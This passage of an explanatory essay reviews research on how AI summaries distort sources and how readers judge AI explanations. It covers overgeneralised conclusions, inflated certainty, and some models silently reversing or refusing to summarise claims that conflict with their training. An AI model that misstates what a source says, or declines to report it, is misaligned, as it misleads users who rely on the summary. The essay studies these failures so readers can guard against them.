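Each line in the right-hand column looks right because it would be a good summary of some other report, and a buyer who has only the summary can't tell which report it came from. Suppose that out of 400 structural reports, 100 state that movement has stopped and 300 state only that the gauges showed no movement for nine months, and that the AI writes "has stopped" for 95 of the first group and 180 of the second. A buyer who reads "has stopped" then has about a one in three chance (95 out of 275) of holding a report that supports it, and reading the summary more carefully does not improve that chance.

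A reader can look up an invented court case, like those in *Mata*, but has nothing to look up when a summary omits something. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether the reader can recover what a summary removes matters more than how much it removes, and they want AI literature tools to report both. A buyer who has the 60 pages can recover the nine months in a few minutes, but someone who received only the summary may have no way to do so.

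### Wider scope

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest study of AI summaries that widen the scope of a source's claims. Peters and Chin-Yee tested 10 models, some from early 2024 and others from March 2025, on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. The tests produced 4,900 summaries in total.

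Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each summary was true. They looked for three features in the way it stated the results:

- a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "many" or number, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, which turns what happened in one sample into how things are
- a recommendation, where the authors might only have described a result

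A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had one of these features and the original had none. For example, one abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, worked better than a placebo at two specific weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

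Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a general claim of this kind. Depending on the prompt, 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, compared with 76 to 93 of Llama 3.3's and 46 to 87 of DeepSeek's. Subtracting the original 20 gives the study's headline range of 26–73% for these three models. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

These figures are based on wording, and some of the changes are trivial. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated with" less cancer. That would mislead few people. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general claims are often warranted and useful, but they judge a summary by what the source claimed because that is what the user asked for. This is a reasonable standard for faithfulness, but it means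 that the 73% figure doesn't measure how often the summaries make false statements.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The AI summaries were more likely to contain general claims. Their odds of doing so were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

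It is tempting to read 4.85 as "nearly five times as often", and the paper's own abstract describes the AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That is roughly right only when both probabilities are small:

| Share of human summaries with a general claim | Share of AI summaries at an odds ratio of 4.85 | How many times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.5 |
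| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

Larger odds ratios are even easier to misread. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but with a simple prompt, its medical summaries were only about four and a half times as likely as the abstracts to contain a general claim (89 of 100 summaries, compared with 20 of the abstracts).

Readers can't tell from an odds ratio alone how common general claims were in either group or whether any of them were false. The 4.85 also pools several models, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. The regression results imply odds ratios relative to the human summaries of about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek.

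Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse, raising the odds of a general claim to 1.9 times those with a simple request. The number of DeepSeek summaries with such claims rose from 46 to 87, although the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the effect is similar to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to.

### How people read unquantified claims

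How much harm a generic does depends on how people understand it. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could be about everyone who takes statins, most of them, or the patients in one trial. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was, both on five-point scales.

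Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower for how widely they apply, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. The gaps were larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated more than a point higher than laypeople did. So a scientist may intend a generic fairly narrowly and lay readers may take it more broadly. The models' ratings fit with their frequent use of generics, though the ratings are not beliefs, and rating a sentence is a different task from summarising a paper.

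Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how widely they thought the generics applied. Those groups were small, with fewer than 33 people each, but the result suggests that an engineer reading about statins has little advantage over a layperson.

The past tense seems to help specialists more than the public. When a generic claim was changed to the past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely the finding applied fell by about half a point more than laypeople's. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found no difference in how readers judged generic and past-tense headlines, but readers saw headlines with the word "some" as slightly less generalisable. If this pattern holds, many of the tense changes in the 2025 study had little effect on lay readers, while the loss of a number or a named group affected them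 more.

Peters and colleagues also asked for the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and one reason it gave was that this form is "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as most people did.

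### From "may" to "is"

A summary can keep the right patients and doses and still make a tentative finding sound settled. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this as the difference in expressed certainty between an original text and a model's version of it:

δ = c(model's version) − c(original),

where c runs from 0 for no certainty to 1 for complete certainty. If "may cause" scores 0.5 and "causes" scores 0.9, δ is +0.4. They call the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero the certainty distortion.

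Existing software for scoring a single text gave high scores to almost everything, so Belem and colleagues estimated δ by comparing texts in pairs. They showed GPT-5.4 mini both texts without saying which was the original, and asked which stated the main finding with more certainty. The model answered on a five-step scale, which they later converted to numbers from −2 to 2. They also asked with the texts in reverse order, and treated contradictory answers as a tie.

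To validate the method, 129 people made the same kind of comparison on 240 pairs. Their agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average person's judgements correlated at 0.34 with the consensus of the others, while GPT-5.4 mini's correlated at 0.47. The model is therefore a better guide to the typical reader's judgement than another reader would be. But people would dispute many of its individual verdicts, so the rates below are more useful for comparing tasks and directions than as exact counts of errors.

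The main experiments used single sentences, 397 stating scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
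| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and in radiology Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. In one radiology report, a doctor wrote that extra space behind the breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other possibilities. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong illness.

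When models paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, they made more of them sound more certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done this to 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which gave the models more to remove each time. A house buyer could easily end up with a repeatedly paraphrased report if the seller's agent used one AI to condense the engineer's report and the buyer gave the result to another.

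### Larger models, whole documents and better prompts

Most of the models in that table are small, cheap versions. Belem and colleagues tested larger ones on news rewriting. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, fewer than Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than nano. GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of only 15.1% of findings, so it must have lowered it for about 31%. The tendency to exaggerate is therefore common but not universal, although GPT-5.4 mostly raised certainty when paraphrasing radiology.

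Belem and colleagues also tested the five original models on whole documents, which are closer to what most people ask an AI to summarise. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in academic abstracts, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. The rate of change was 2–5% for full radiology findings. The researchers have not yet validated this version of the measure against human judgements.

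Belem and colleagues reduced distortion somewhat by telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. That removes the overall bias, but a reader with one summary still has about a 40% chance of getting a sentence whose certainty has changed.

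The two research groups got different results for another remedy, setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes its output least random. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of overgeneralising at this setting, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion. The groups measured different things with different models, so both may be right, but a reader should not count on the setting to make a summary faithful.

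### Framing, reversal and invention

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews. They used another model to class each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two classes differed in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, and each model changed positive to negative or the reverse in at most about 4% of its summaries. About 6% of summaries gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source than to its middle. The models were GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, so the 21.86% is probably a poor guide to current systems.

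A model can also change a source because the source conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair used the same template and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents that agreed and 66.7% of those that conflicted. Larger models were often worse. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap between the two kinds of document was 7 percentage points for the smallest model and 26 for the 70B version.

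Readers can easily notice some of these failures, such as refusals. When the conflicting claim was health or science misinformation or a social prejudice, Claude refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B, an open research model, silently reversed 46.9% of such claims, up from 6.2% before it was trained on which of two answers people prefer.

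Someone who asks an AI what a document claims needs to know, even if the claim is wrong. Many people would be glad if an AI declined to repeat a false health claim, but it might also decline to repeat a real discovery that overturns accepted opinion. Whether the AI agrees with the source probably does not explain most of the lost hedges in ordinary summaries, however. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a scientific finding and how it changed the finding's certainty.

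In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, using prompts that told them to use only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55. With only one annotator and 51 summaries, this is weak evidence of how often models invent content, but it suggests that telling them not to is not enough to prevent it.

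Williams also cites a much larger study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and judged 44% of it serious enough to affect a patient's care. Even at that rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one invention if errors fell at random. Vectara, an AI company, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising a private set of articles. The ranking helps buyers compare how often models invent content, but a good score doesn't show that a model's summaries keep the limits a buyer needs to know about.

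### Summaries of abstracts

An AI summary can also be faithful to an article's abstract but not to the full article. If the article is behind a paywall, the AI may have read only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the other two, which were the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally strong.

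All the articles came from one publisher and one model did all the scoring. Thelwall also did not test whether AI answers based on abstracts are more confident than answers based on full articles, although it would be surprising if they were not. Peters and Chin-Yee's data suggest the same, since 88 of their 100 abstracts from general science journals contained a general claim before they were summarized. Even a perfectly faithful summary would repeat any exaggeration in the abstract.

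### Comparison with human writers

The human alternatives to an AI summary, such as expert digests, press releases and newspaper stories, differ a great deal. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five sets of documents. Raters who did not know who had written each summary scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but scored GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans for coherence. AI judges also preferred the human summaries overall when each model's verdicts on its own summaries were excluded. The split between faithfulness and coherence is a problem for non-experts, who can judge a summary's coherence by reading it but need the source to judge its faithfulness.

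Some results favour AI. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, AI summaries of cancer research scored 88.9% for faithfulness, while human-written plain-language summaries scored 61.6%. But the AI sample had only ten papers, and the human summaries came from a different dataset. People who write for the public also add background missing from the paper, which a checker may count as invention. Liu and colleagues saw this in their science news data. The human summaries scored below the AI average when checkers used only the source, but their scores recovered when checkers also used outside knowledge. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, an exploratory comparison, found that AI made about as many errors as human annotators.

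Press officers and journalists exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated in media coverage. They also applied their own measure to the human-written news stories in their dataset and found changed certainty in 23.9%, compared with 44–75% for AI versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had not received the same instructions as the models, but it suggests that imitation of journalists doesn't fully explain the models' changes.

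Press releases and news reports can also change the findings of research on AI errors. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about Peters and Chin-Yee's study, reported that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study had measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were inaccurate. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that AI assistants "misrepresent news content in 45% of cases", based on a test by 22 public broadcasters. According to the EBU (2025), the association that ran the test, 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, and the worst assistant's score was largely due to poor sourcing. The broadcasters tested answers to questions about the news, not summaries of a supplied text.

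An AI summary often has only one reader, so nobody else can notice what is wrong with it, whereas anyone can read a press release and complain about it.

### How far the findings apply to current models

The models in most of these studies are no longer the best available. Those tested by Alessa and colleagues are very old by the standards of the field, and the newest that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from March 2025. The largest models in the studies by Belem and Liu are more recent, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The 73% and 21.86% figures are therefore not reliable estimates of the error rate of an AI in use today.

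Recent AI systems still misdescribe their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, and let them search only earlier literature. In 43 cases, an answer described an earlier paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important respect. A separate check of the papers found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong because the paper differed in several respects. When asked for a yes or no, Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

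Zyskind's systems were describing papers they had found, not summarising a document a user had supplied, so this is indirect evidence about the house buyer's case. But it shows that a very capable model can still overstate what a source covers. It is also unclear from the older work whether models are improving. Most of the newer models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did worse than the older ones. In Belem's news task, larger Claude models did better than smaller ones, but larger GPT models did not.

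### Checking a summary against its source

The same systems were much better at checking a claim than at writing it. Given the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a larger test with questions adapted from published papers, three of them rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and accepted 230 of 245 correct ones. If checking a summary of the structural report worked equally well, a pass would raise the probability that the summary is faithful from the buyer's original 0.85 to about 0.98, and a fail would lower it to about 0.29. These probabilities are only illustrative, because the test results come from a different task, but checking the summary in a new conversation with the document attached takes the buyer very little effort.

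The buyer should then look at the document too. Comparing two sentences takes much less expertise than evaluating the work. Four questions cover most of the known distortions:

- **Which sentence supports this?** Ask for the exact words and the page, and search the document for them. If the words are not there, the summary has failed. If they are, read the paragraph around them, because a real quotation can still give a misleading picture.
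- **What exactly did the authors study?** Look for the number and kind of people or things, the place and the length of time. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that drafts medical reviews with AI, includes a scan for 12 kinds of overclaiming. One of its examples is a sentence beginning "All patients with cancer should", based on a study of a single type of breast cancer.
- **How firmly did they put it?** Compare the verbs and the hedges. *meta-pipe* flags "caused" when a study only observed people without assigning treatments at random, and "clearly" or "proves" when the result is uncertain.
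- **What limitations did they state?** Ask whether the AI had the full text or only an abstract, then find the limitations in the document itself. They are often in the discussion or near the end.

The buyer who does this finds the nine-month limit on page 41. They may not know whether nine months is long enough for a house on clay, but they can now ask the engineer.

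## How readers judge explanations they cannot check

Many people will not take the few minutes needed to check a summary against page 41. They will read the AI's explanation and believe it if it makes sense to them. That works only if explanations that seem good to a non-expert are right more often than ones that seem bad. Researchers have tested this mainly with questions of fact, which are easier to score than explanations of long documents like the house buyer's report.

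### Overreliance and underreliance

A reader who accepts a wrong explanation is overrelying on the AI, and a reader who rejects a right one is underrelying on it.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Surveys often ask how much people trust AI, but average trust doesn't show how often they accept wrong explanations or reject right ones. Suppose two readers each judge 100 explanations, of which 80 are right. The first accepts only the 80 right ones, while the second accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both accept 80 and would look equally trusting in a survey, but the second does no better than someone who accepts four in five at random.

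To tell these buyers apart, one needs the share of right explanations they accept, *h*, and the share of wrong ones they accept, *f*. If the AI is right with probability *p*, an explanation that the reader accepts is right with probability

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is 1 for the first buyer. For the second, *h* and *f* are both 0.8, so they cancel out and leave *p*, which is also 0.8. Whenever the two rates are equal, a reader's judgement adds no information beyond the AI's accuracy.

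### Confidence and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones by reading what it wrote. Each of 301 people read an AI's answers to 40 academic or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users do not normally see.

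One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. On the academic questions, people also thought the AI was right more often than it was. The models' internal confidence therefore carried some information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

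In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

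Readers were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". When the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording fit the model's internal confidence, readers' judgements improved, and so did their calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matched how often the AI was right. But hedges help only if they appear in the right places, and AI summaries often change how certain a claim sounds. The models in this study are also old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

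### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people relied on an AI's correct answers and how often they relied on its incorrect ones, a difference that average trust conceals. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Participants saw the answer alone on some questions, and with an explanation, links to three sources, or both on others.

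| What the reader saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers were often more plausible. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

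Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta justified its answers. When Theta gave explanations without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence here on whether explanations seem better to readers when the answers are right, and on these questions they did not. When Theta also gave sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so readers could then see some difference.

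Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions, so something else about the three questions may account for part of the difference.

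### Explanations for false answers

An AI can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and two papers from one experiment show how much the explanation adds. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,192 people who rated either news headlines or trivia. The later version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 who rated headlines. That smaller sample is probably the better one to use, because the first paper gets one of its trivia examples wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation deceptive for correctly saying that the box is bright orange.

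Each person rated how true 20 headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, then saw an AI verdict on each and could change the rating. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3, a model from 2020, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because…". "Deceptive" here means that an explanation supported the wrong verdict.

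A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less misled. People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

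Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as in earlier research on fake news. But deceptive explanations may simply have had more room to change the ratings. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The finding therefore does not show that false explanations are better arguments than true ones.

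The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be correct if the explanation is true. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less persuasive than valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The result for false headlines gives non-experts some hope, because people can often follow an argument's logic without knowing its subject. But a valid argument can still have false premises, which readers can detect only if they know the subject or look it up.

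### Evidence beside the explanation

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdicts. In it, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Two boxes beside each verdict opened to show the documents the AI had used. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

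Overall, 64% of the readers opened both documents for every claim, and only three readers opened none. They accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a much larger gap than any in Theta's table. If those rates held for an AI that was right 85% of the time, about 92% of the verdicts readers accepted would be right, but so would about 70% of those they declined to use. Declining a verdict is therefore a good reason to look further but a poor reason to believe the opposite.

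Every participant had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from them. The questions and the AI also differed from Theta's, and choosing "do more research" is easier than declaring an answer wrong. Warren and colleagues did compare types of explanation, and found no significant difference in reliance between people who saw the AI's reasons for its verdict, people who saw reasons for its uncertainty, and people who saw neither.

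Explanations led people to check less. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Some of that drop is sensible, since a good explanation can save reading. But it suggests that the house buyer could ask the AI to put the sentence from page 41 directly beside its conclusion, where reading it takes no extra effort, because a page reference alone is easy to ignore.

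People also accepted more of the AI's verdicts when its certainty score was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The scores could not have helped anyone in this experiment, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at both levels. A percentage beside an AI's answer deserves attention only if somebody has shown that it predicts accuracy.

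### Clinicians and a biased AI

Medical training does not necessarily make someone good at judging an AI's explanations, even on medical questions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

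Clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that the standard model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model made them significantly less accurate, and its explanations, based on the chest X-rays, "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models", the researchers say in Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*.

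Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. These clinicians could evaluate a chest X-ray, but few would have known how to evaluate a picture of what had influenced a model, so they were non-experts on that question.

Explanations can also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had explanations. The further gain from explanations was not significant.

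### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Someone who uses a toilet every day can easily mistake familiarity with it for knowing what happens in the cistern.

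An AI explanation could easily have the same effect. When Theta gave only a right answer, participants wrote a follow-up question 71% of the time, but only 28% of the time when it also gave an explanation. For wrong answers without sources, an explanation lowered the figure from 65% to 28%. Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than understanding, so this is indirect evidence, but it shows that an explanation can stop readers from asking more questions whether or not the answer is right.

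To study what people think an explanation has told them, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decisions on applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood the information they were given. But when asked for something that was missing, they often worked out an answer from their own assumptions without noticing. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature, such as a debt, were different. Some participants used the curve to judge how important the feature was to the AI's decision, which it did not show.

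Giving these participants more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question, explains why, and offers one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved users' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. The house buyer who takes "has stopped" to mean "will not start again" is making the same kind of mistake, and could ask the AI, "What can't I conclude from this explanation?"

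People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

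A buyer can test their own understanding with Rozenblit and Keil's method, by closing the AI's answer and writing down how a leaking drain could crack a bay window. Getting stuck would show that they understood less than they thought, but finishing would not show that a leak caused these particular cracks.

### Which cues carry information

A feature of an explanation is a useful cue if it is more common in right explanations than in wrong ones, or the reverse. Length was not a useful cue in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, because longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

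Fluency is probably not a reliable sign of sound work either. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with training in machine learning or a related subject to rate abstracts of research papers. Each paper had its original abstract, a version that a small AI model had written from the full paper, and a version in which the model had edited the original. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity and trustworthiness. The model had edited them using only the title and original abstract, so it may have made the existing reasons easier to follow, but it had no further evidence that the research was sound. The versions written entirely by AI received the lowest ratings, so readers did not favour AI writing in general.

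Technical vocabulary is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right, because an AI can use it to support a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. Danry and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI blames vaccine production for climate change and mentions lyophilisation and chromatography. Both are real steps in making vaccines, but neither is known to produce significant greenhouse gas emissions. Numbers can also mislead. In a study by Warren and colleagues, some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible, although they did not know who had written it.

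An internal contradiction is much more useful, because the two statements cannot both be true. Finding no contradiction is weaker evidence. Nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers were free of contradictions, as were all 12 for its right answers. If those proportions held generally, finding no contradiction would raise the probability that an AI's answer is right from 0.85 to only about 0.88. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would make the absence of contradictions even weaker evidence.

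A source helps most when the reader opens it and finds the claim there. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but the buyer cannot assume that links always are.

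### What readers gain from good explanations

One could object that these experiments focus on failures, and that people often learn from good explanations. Explanations did raise agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 percentage points, so without them readers would have rejected more true answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit in medicine, but its participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could detect underreliance but not overreliance.

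The form of an explanation can also affect how well readers spot errors. Danry and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were better at spotting logically flawed statements when an AI turned its explanation into questions than when an AI that was always right gave ordinary explanations. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' study said the AI's explanations had helped them find errors in its logic, which they could do because they had the documents to compare.

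Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment with Theta, an explanation without sources made readers 11 percentage points more likely to be correct when the AI was right and 4.6 points less likely when it was wrong. On those figures, explanations improve readers' average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. If the AI were right 85% of the time, readers would answer correctly about 60% of the time without explanations and 69% with them.

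That is a real gain, but someone who accepted every answer from the same AI would be right 85% of the time. The comparison is harsh, because the researchers chose questions on which intuition often misleads, and people might defer more to an AI they knew to be accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. When participants overruled the AI on academic questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

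## Testing the source: track records, spot checks and agreement between AIs

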